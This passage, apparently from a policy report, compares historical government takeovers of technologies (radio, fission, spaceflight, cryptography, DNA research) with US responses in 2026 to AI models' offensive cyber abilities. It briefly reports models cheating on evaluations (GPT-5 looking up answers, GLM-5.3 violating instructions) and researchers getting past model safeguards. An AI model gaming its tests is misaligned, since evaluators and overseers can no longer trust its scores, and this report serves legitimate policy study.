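After the war, the U.S. Congress transferred the entire atomic program from the Army to civilian control. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a commission of five civilians, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, and gave it the weapons, laboratories, materials and contracts. The armed forces kept considerable influence. An officer had to head the commission's division for military applications, and a committee of Army and Navy representatives could object to the commission's decisions. With the support of the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy,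 the committee could send the dispute to the president.

Private industry gained very little from the change. The act banned private ownership of fissionable material and of plants that could make enough of it for a bomb. It also revoked patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons and compensated the patent holders. The project stayed at level 5 on the scale from 0 to 5 when it passed from the Army to civilians.

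The act defined "restricted data" as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with all data on producing fissionable material or using it for power. Such information is restricted as soon as someone thinks of it, even if that person doesn't work for the government and no official has marked it secret. Specialists therefore call it "born classified". A scientist without a security clearance could in principle make a discovery and have no right to possess it. The worst offenses carried the death penalty.

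Congress's first draft of the law, from December 1945, was narrower. It would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technology. But legislators found they couldn't draw a line between the two, and early in 1946 news broke that Soviet spies were seeking atomic secrets in the United States and Canada. Quist counts both among the reasons for the stricter law. The spy scare thus helped tighten secrecy in the same months that Congress was giving control to civilians.

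In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission got Scientific American to cut several sentences from an article about the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their private research on uranium centrifuges at the commission's request. The government took a private party to court only once, in 1979, when The Progressive planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge temporarily blocked the article, and the government dropped the case after another publication printed much the same information.

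### Spaceflight

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It did no damage, but its rocket could also carry a warhead, and American officials had not expected the Soviets to launch a satellite first. The armed services already ran nearly all American rocket work, including the Navy's satellite program, whose first full launch attempt blew up on the pad that December.

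The Pentagon responded to Sputnik first, because it could act by directive. In February 1958, four months after the launch, the Secretary of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and gave it the military's space projects. President Eisenhower at first leaned towards leaving all space work with the Pentagon. His science adviser, James Killian, argued for a civilian agency that could work in the open and with other countries, and Eisenhower agreed. He signed the law creating NASA on 29 July, and the agency opened on 1 October. The law left weapons and defense work to the Pentagon and made the president responsible for settling disputes over which projects counted as defense work.

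Over the next two years NASA took over the Army's rocket laboratory in California and its team of rocket engineers in Alabama, so a rival's success moved some of the work out of military hands. But secret military work grew too, so the public program alone made civilian control look more complete than it was. Eisenhower approved a secret spy-satellite program in the same month that ARPA opened, and the agency that later ran such satellites was kept secret until 1992.

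### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, the NSA did almost all serious work on codes in the United States. In November 1976, Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange messages that outsiders can't read. Within a year, other academics had a working version. The trigger was people outside the government learning to do something the NSA wanted to keep to itself, rather than a war or an accident.

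The NSA had no authority over universities, so it worked through civilian offices that had power. In April 1978 the Patent Office, on the NSA's advice, put secrecy orders on two applications, one from a computer scientist in Wisconsin and the other from a group of amateur inventors in Seattle who had designed a voice scrambler. The inventors faced prison if they discussed their work. They went to the newspapers, and the government lifted both orders within months. The NSA then negotiated a voluntary system in which researchers could send it their papers before publication.

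Export rules on encryption lasted much longer. The State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, so American companies usually had to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad. By the 1990s foreign firms were selling strong encryption, anyone could download it, and American companies were complaining about lost sales. A chip proposed in 1993, which would have left a spare key with the government, found few buyers. In 1996 a federal judge held that computer code was a form of speech, and President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. In January 2000 new rules let companies export most retail products after a single review. The NSA had kept a large say over a civilian technology for more than twenty years without an emergency to justify it, and lost most of that say when the technology became an ordinary part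 of commerce.

### Recombinant DNA and dangerous pathogens

In both biological cases the power went to civilians, although one began with a worry and the other with murder.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have combined from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments because a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease. Most laboratories complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume under containment rules, with the strictest rules for the riskiest experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, turned these rules into guidelines in June 1976.

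The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA bound only laboratories that took NIH money, though most private companies said they would comply. Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone but passed none. The NIH relaxed the rules from 1978 onwards, as more experiments were done without harm. The military had little claim on the field because President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. If the technique had been developed ten years earlier, the Army might have taken much more interest.

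The anthrax letters, which began a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, killed five people and made 17 others ill. American troops were in Afghanistan by October, and officials feared more attacks at home. Peacetime institutions rarely face conditions more favorable to military control. Even so, the law that Congress passed in June 2002 put the health and agriculture departments in charge of regulating select agents, a list of dangerous germs and toxins. Laboratories that kept any of them had to register, and the FBI had to check the people who handled them.

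The health department had begun regulating shipments of these agents in 1997, after a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail, and the new law extended its authority to possession and use. The FBI later concluded that the sender of the letters was a scientist at the Army's own biodefense laboratory, though a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove this. If the FBI was right, military custody would not have addressed the danger.

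### The cases side by side

The table gives radio and fission two rows each because control of both changed hands. The numbers are rough placements on the report's scale of control.

| Technology | What set the government moving | Delay | Who gained control | Level | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 1912 | Treaty duty, then the Titanic | 4 months after the sinking | Commerce and Labor Department | 2 | Stronger civilian law in 1927 |
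| Radio, 1917 | Entry into the First World War | None | Navy | 5 | Private stations returned in 1920 |
| Fission, 1942 | Fear of a German bomb, then the MAUD report | 32 months after Roosevelt got the letter | Army | 5 | Passed to civilians in 1947 |
| Fission, 1946 | The bomb's use and the end of the war | 12 months after Hiroshima | Atomic Energy Commission | 5 | Looser from 1954; secrecy category remains |
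| Spaceflight | Sputnik | 4 months for ARPA, 10 for the NASA law | Pentagon and NASA | 5 | Division remains |
| Cryptography | Publication of public-key methods | 17 months to the secrecy orders | NSA, through patent and export officials | 2 | Orders lifted in 1978, most export limits by 2000 |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' fear of an accident | 23 months from Berg's appeal | NIH | 3 | Relaxed from 1978 |
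| Pathogens | Anthrax letters | 9 months | Health and agriculture departments | 3 | Still in force |

These cases are a poor sample. They all come from one country, and each is included because the government became alarmed and acted. The table leaves out technologies that never worried officials and those that worried them but led to no action, so it can't show how often alarm leads to control. Small changes in the selection would change the pattern too. For example, the US government also took over the telephone network and the railroads during the First World War, and it put civilian officials in charge of both.

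### War, accidents and rivals

The armed forces gained outright control twice, in 1917 and 1942, both times while the country was at war. Neither the real accident nor the feared one gave them comparable control. This supports the idea that war predicts military control better than accidents do, though with only two wartime cases, the pattern could easily be luck.

War also played a smaller part in these takeovers than the dates suggest. Daniels had his plan for radio months before the declaration of war, and Roosevelt had chosen his military policy group before Pearl Harbor. In both cases someone had already decided what the government should do, and the war removed the obstacles. A forecaster looking for signs of the next takeover might learn more from draft bills and dormant emergency clauses than from the likelihood of war.

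Which agency was already doing the work explains the outcomes for cryptography and the anthrax letters better than war does. The NSA already dominated code-making when it gained a veto in peacetime. The health department already regulated shipments of germs, and civilians stayed in charge after the anthrax attack even though it came during a war. The pattern also holds for the NIH, which was paying for most of the DNA research, and for the Navy, which had its own radio network in 1917. It fails for NASA, since Eisenhower gave a new civilian agency work that the armed services had been doing. The rule gives no clear answer for frontier AI, because the Commerce Department's testing center and the NSA both already have a role.

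The trigger seems to have affected the kind of control as well as who held it. Accidents and the anthrax attack led to rules on licensing, containment and registration. Fear of a rival, first Germany and then the Soviet Union, led to huge state projects. This history supports forecasters who expect competition with China, rather than a disaster, to produce a national AI project. But it doesn't show whether civilians or the military would run it, because Sputnik, the clearest case of a rival's achievement as the trigger, led to a civilian agency and a military one in the same year.

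### Private ownership and wide diffusion

Private ownership did not stop the Navy from taking over radio stations in 1917. Marconi had already fought the censors in court and lost, and when war came the government took the stations it wanted in a day. Ownership mattered afterwards, because the company and its allies had property to reclaim, had organized against a permanent government monopoly since 1916, and found a sympathetic Congress. Fission had hardly any private owners to resist government control, because the plants were built with public money. The leading AI companies are far more like Marconi in their private ownership, and they are much richer, which suggests that they could do more to end government control than to prevent it in an emergency.

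Once a technology had spread, the government found ideas harder to control than physical objects. It could not keep encryption in the country after the methods were in journals and the programs were on foreign computers, and its one lawsuit over atomic secrets failed as soon as someone else published them. Thousands of researchers worked with dangerous germs in 2001, but registration still worked tolerably well because inspectors could visit laboratories and open their freezers. Uranium was easier still to control because making bomb fuel took enormous plants.

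A frontier model is like uranium during training, when it needs a vast data center, and like encryption once its weights are public. The historical cases therefore suggest that governments have strong leverage over the companies that train the largest models and very little over a model that has already spread. They are less informative about a model whose weights only its developer and a few thieves have.

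### Whether control came back

Only radio clearly returned to its owners because an emergency ended. The power to seize the stations came from a clause that applied only in war or disaster, so Daniels needed a new law to keep control after that, and Congress refused to pass one. The Atomic Energy Act and the select agent law were permanent, and the danger each addressed outlasted the crisis. The Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the reason for atomic secrecy before Congress finished the bill.

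Controls that remained after an emergency ended loosened when someone could make money from the technology. In Quist's account, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened much nuclear information to companies that wanted to build power reactors. It also changed the test for releasing a secret. Under the 1946 act, officials had to find that information could be published without "adversely affecting" national security, whereas after 1954 they only had to find that publication posed no "undue risk". Exporters similarly helped free encryption from controls, but nobody had a comparable commercial reason to want easier access to anthrax. Biologists could cite years of safe experiments when they asked the NIH for looser rules.

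The secrecy category, "restricted data", remained in force through all of these changes. In June 2001, the Secretary of Energy ruled that it covered privately developed information about enriching uranium with lasers.

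## Offensive cyber capability

Cyber skill is the most likely first trigger for national-security control of AI because the NSA has deep expertise in hacking, as it had in cryptography in the 1970s. Intercepting foreign communications often requires breaking into foreign computers, so the agency employs people who can tell a clever attack from a routine one. They can also compare a model with the NSA's secret tools, which outside testers can't do.

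Cyber tests are quicker and safer than tests of most other dangerous abilities. An attack on a copy of a network works or fails, usually within hours or days. Making a pathogen to check a model's recipe for it, by contrast, would be unsafe.

Intelligence agencies want to use offensive cyber capability and deny it to others. An unknown flaw in popular software is valuable to them until the maker repairs it. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it for its own operations. A model that finds thousands of flaws disrupts this arrangement because it could give the agencies new flaws to exploit, arm their rivals, or help software makers repair flaws the agencies already exploit. The NSA would therefore want early access to such a model even if American networks were safe, so a cyber scare could as easily be a pretext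 for government control as a trigger for it.

### Finding flaws and building exploits

The concern in the forecasts is a model that lets a small group carry out cyberattacks that only well-funded states could manage before. Such a model has to find software flaws unknown to the makers (zero-days), write programs that take advantage of them (exploits), and combine exploits with many other steps to take over a whole network. A model can be good at one of these and poor at the next.

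Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to make offensive cyber capability a public issue. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

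To measure flaw discovery, testers point a model at real software and check what it reports. The model can't have memorized previously unknown flaws in training, as it could the answers to older tests. Other software can often confirm that a flaw is real, but a person has to judge how serious it is. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The claim of thousands of serious flaws extrapolates from that result to reports that no person had reviewed. Outsiders couldn't check most of the claim, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details.

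The exploit results were a bigger surprise. Anthropic had given its earlier model, Opus 4.6, a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and the model built working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the test, Mythos Preview built 181. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws, and the test ran the engine without the full browser's other defenses. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

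Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Mythos Preview's ability to assemble complete attacks worried Anthropic more than its ability to find flaws. Finding a flaw does not always lead to a working exploit. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that years of automated testing had missed, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that separates customers' programs on shared computers, but failed to build a working exploit for it.

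Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. This is a clear example of uplift, but it is an anecdote from the company that built the model. A controlled comparison of novices with and without the model would be better evidence.

### Simulated intrusions and what they leave out

The best public evidence on AI's ability to carry out whole intrusions comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. Its main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

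AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the company network range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level single tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It failed a second range that simulates industrial equipment, but a month later a newer version completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

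These ranges were easier than many real targets. They had no defenders watching the network, few defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The NSA cares most about well-defended systems, and a state's advantage over criminals also includes patience, informants and the ability to stay hidden for months. The public scores don't measure any of these, so the claim that a model matches a state is still an inference. An agency could test the claim in secret, so officials might conclude that the trigger had occurred without the public seeing the evidence.

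Scores can also be too high because models cheat. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved some practice challenges by looking up the answers online. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, violated instructions, though the model also carried out multistage attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

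Other problems make scores too low. The models AISI tested were still improving when they reached the spending limit. In a Lyptus Research study, giving GPT-5.3-Codex five times as much text to work with raised the length of task it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Officials therefore need to know how much testers spent to get a score, because an attacker with more money may get more out of the same model.

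### HAWK and the newest models

In July 2026 Mythos Preview came even closer to the NSA's traditional work when, working with one researcher, it found a mathematical weakness in HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or update comes from its claimed sender. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

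The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually count strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no damage and probably prevented some. But an intelligence agency has to consider what would happen if a rival found such a weakness in a cipher already in use and kept it secret. Unlike a flaw in one program, which needs one repair, a broken cipher can expose everything that relies on it.

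Newer models have since passed Mythos Preview on a cyber index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several tests. In Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*, Mythos Preview scores 165, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and some are based on only a few tests.

Models' cyber capabilities have also improved faster than testers expected. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quoted a Stanford review's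 warning that tests meant to last for years now last for months.

### The companies' own thresholds

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two cyber thresholds. A model is "High" if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if it can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards before the release of a High model, and also during the development of a Critical one, because a model that capable could be dangerous inside the company.

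| Company | Cyber threshold | Whether a model has crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Yes: OpenAI has treated models as High since GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Critical | Possibly: OpenAI had early evidence about Astra in August 2026 |
| Google | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm (2025 framework) | Not in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only the early-warning mark below it |
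| Anthropic | No formal cyber threshold in its 2025 policy, which listed cyber operations for further study | None to cross |

OpenAI first said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, and it paused some work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that the model might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

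The thresholds have only loosely matched what companies do. Anthropic was the most cautious about release, although it had the weakest formal rule. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers so they could repair important software before similar models became common. OpenAI was preparing a similar restricted release at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Both companies acted voluntarily, so these decisions are at level 0 on the scale of control.

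These frameworks don't transfer any decision to the government. But a company's public statement that its own product may be critically dangerous gives an official who wants to intervene a strong argument. The US order of June 2026, which includes a classified cyber test, gave the NSA its own threshold.

### Defenders need the same models

A model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for the defenders who repair them. The companies recognize this in their policies. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks developers to weigh the benefits to defenders alongside the risks.

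The benefits so far are large. Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to the model and to much better techniques for directing models and filtering their output.

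Restrictions can leave defenders worse off. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, American frontier models refused to help because of their safeguards. The company used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. A government that limits access to American models could push more defenders to use Chinese ones. It would also have to decide who counts as a defender. Glasswing could begin with large software makers, but a small hospital has no obvious way to qualify.

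### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction on one American model also matters less once anyone can download an equally capable one. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared open-weight and closed models for Epoch AI in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cyber index, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

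In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a slightly shorter lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate was higher partly because it counted back from October, even though GLM-5.3 had come out in August, while AISI measured from one model's release to the other's. Epoch AI's comparison gives about four or five months under AISI's method.

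The lag also depends on the task. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on AISI's short tasks, but on the simulated company network it only matched a closed model nearly seven months old. It may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or been unable to sustain a long plan, and the test doesn't show which. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, well below the leading models.

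AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. Mythos 5 was a frontier model when Anthropic released it in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, performed about as well. AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, which would mean that open models are improving about as fast as closed ones.

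These lags might underestimate what a restriction could achieve, because most of the leading American models were on sale while the Chinese companies were catching up. Tighter access would make distillation harder. But Mythos Preview suggests the effect would be modest. Anthropic kept it from the public, and less than six months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that openly available models with similar abilities "have now arrived". The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think its rival is reckless, but AISI also met little resistance when it tested other open models.

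The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) seem to have reached a similar view. In June they warned organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict these abilities to well-meaning users. Uren also thought progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot.

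### Whether a few months are worth having

"Moot" is too strong, because software takes time to repair and much of that work can be done in a few months. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, almost all the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. If attackers had acquired an equally capable model that day, they could have searched for those flaws while the software's makers were still reading the reports.

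After a developer writes a patch, users remain exposed until they install it, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic tested this on 18 recent Firefox patches, and Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of them. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) later showed that GLM-5.3 could do something similar with Firefox patches that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each, work that skilled defenders could once expect to take an attacker a while.

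The PHP flaws of October 2026 show how short the dangerous period can be. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), its maintainers issued emergency fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organizations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

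Defenders found these flaws before any known attacker did, which is the purpose of a head start. But a website owner who heard about them on 21 October had only days to act, no matter how far behind the open models were. A lag of several months gives defenders more time to find flaws while attackers have weaker tools. It does much less for organizations that are slow to install repairs, such as a factory that can't easily stop its machines. Those organizations would need money and staff more than a restriction on an AI company.

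In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month without much visible harm. After the PHP flaws and a run of other disclosures that people called "Black October", he largely stands by this but is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack; the Firefox exploits, for example, work only if the attacker gets someone to visit a malicious website. His evidence is fairly good against predictions of immediate collapse, but a few months without much visible harm can't rule out slower damage or intrusions that nobody has noticed.

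The case for delay supports a low level of control, not clearances for every engineer or a merged national project. Early testing or a staged release, at level 1 or 2, can give defenders most of the head start, and the case weakens as open models catch up. An agency that wants the best hacking tool for its own operations has a more lasting motive for control, because each new frontier model gives it several more months of advantage over anyone using open models.

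## What the US government did after Mythos, June to October 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 was close to a test of the forecasts. It made a worrying ability public under a president who had promised to leave AI companies alone, and officials had to decide how to respond. Over the next six months, they gave the NSA a formal role in judging new models, blocked two Anthropic models, delayed one from OpenAI, and then invited the companies to police themselves.

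### The order of 2 June

The White House changed course within a month. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that in early May large technology companies agreed to let the government test their models before release, though officials were not blocking any releases. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported at the same time that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, and linked the change to Mythos and other models that search for security flaws.

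Spy agencies and the Commerce Department both wanted to do the testing, and the plans for an executive order seemed to favor the spy agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model testing* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute.

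An early draft of the order asked companies for access 90 days before release. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president on AI, reportedly led the opposition to the draft. The final version asked for 30 days, which Sacks welcomed because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

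Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. They can also give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", who get the models early and whom the government helps choose. The public launch may come weeks after that release, so the government could have access much more than a month before ordinary users. Even so, the Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to find every risk.

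The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration had little choice because, as Just Security pointed out, a compulsory scheme would have needed either an existing law, which the order doesn't cite, or a new one from Congress.

Mythos passes the tests for a real trigger of this order reasonably well. It was announced eight weeks before the order. The order also fits the danger, because Mythos Preview had found software flaws much faster than people could fix them, and the order puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates finding flaws and distributing repairs. Mythos does worst on the citation test, since the order names no model, though news reports at the time repeatedly named Mythos. Other companies released models with similar abilities within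 months, so a comparable order might have followed later in the year even without Mythos.

Civilian bodies help design the system, but the NSA's director makes the final decision on which models it covers. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) interprets the order as also letting the director decide when developers see the results.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version and had stronger safeguards. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers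 were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

The government did not publish its directive, and early public accounts of it came mostly from Anthropic and the press. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters under that law to companies that sell chips to China, but it had never sent one this broad.

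The classified benchmark played no part in the decision, because the agencies had until 1 August to create it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary", with no formal testing or agreed threshold behind it. When a public release first alarmed the government, it acted without the procedure it had just ordered for handling dangerous models.

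DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. This is modest evidence that the NSA was not behind the ban, because it would probably have arranged an exception for itself. The Commerce Department, a civilian department, issued the directive and later withdrew it.

Commerce withdrew its restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), his letter exempted named organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. All the named organizations were American. Commerce removed the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public worldwide on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government's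 latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later.

### Why Commerce acted on 12 June

In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman lists three competing explanations for the ban: a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic's sharing of a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company, and Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. Froman thinks we may never know which was decisive, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

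The weakness in the safeguards is the explanation with the best evidence. A researcher at Amazon found a way around them that might have helped attackers, and Amazon's chief executive told officials. A frenzied argument inside the administration followed, and then the ban. Anthropic also said the government was concerned about ways to bypass its safeguards. This explanation passes the timing test and, if Anthropic described the directive accurately, the citation test.

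The directive let Americans keep using the models, although an American criminal could use the same trick as a foreign one. This mismatch may reflect the available legal power more than the government's motive, because officials had export controls at their disposal and those apply to foreigners. Anthropic objected that the weakness was minor and that models already on the market for months had it too. If Anthropic is right, the government should have restricted those models as well to be consistent.

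The South Korean explanation fits the ban on foreigners much better and also fits the first relaxation, which helped only American organizations. But Froman attributes it to unnamed people and doesn't date the sharing, so it can't pass the timing test. A government worried about one foreign company could also have blocked exports to that company, as Commerce often does with Chinese firms, without barring Anthropic's own engineers.

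Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over limits on military use was months old by June. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk in February. The quarrel alone doesn't explain why Commerce acted on 12 June and not in March or April. The suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic rests largely on the fact that they initially left its competitors alone, but two weeks later they restricted OpenAI too. They still treated the companies unequally, sending OpenAI a request before its launch but Anthropic a directive after customers had started using its product.

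Amazon's report probably set off the decision, and bad relations with Anthropic may have made the response harsher. If so, the weakness was a real trigger, though perhaps also partly a pretext. It was a smaller trigger than the stolen weights and frightening demonstrations in the forecasts, since a warning about what attackers might do with one product was enough to get that product taken off the market.

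### OpenAI's delay and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. Instead it released them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview", the company said. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the models generally available as fast as it could. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the request as pressure. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

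The government used no public legal instrument against OpenAI, but its request determined who could use a frontier model for almost two weeks. That puts the episode at level 2 on the scale of control. OpenAI said only that the request came from the US government, so outsiders can't tell whether a civilian or a security office made it.

The June order called for a framework by 1 August. The administration reportedly finished it within days of the deadline and decided to keep it secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, complains that a developer can't predict whether the government will review its model, when the 30 days begin or what happens when they run out. By then, about 100 organizations had government approval for early access, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

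De Mooy accepts that review before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. But for years, export rules for encryption listed the key lengths that brought a product under control, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A company could look up its obligations without learning anything about the NSA's abilities. The government could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of hacking ability that lead to a review.

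One part of the framework did become public. In early August the White House told major developers that the testing program would not include open-weight models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that on the same day Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. The exclusion makes commercial sense but is hard to justify as security policy, because testing matters more for a model that nobody can recall than for one its developer can switch off.

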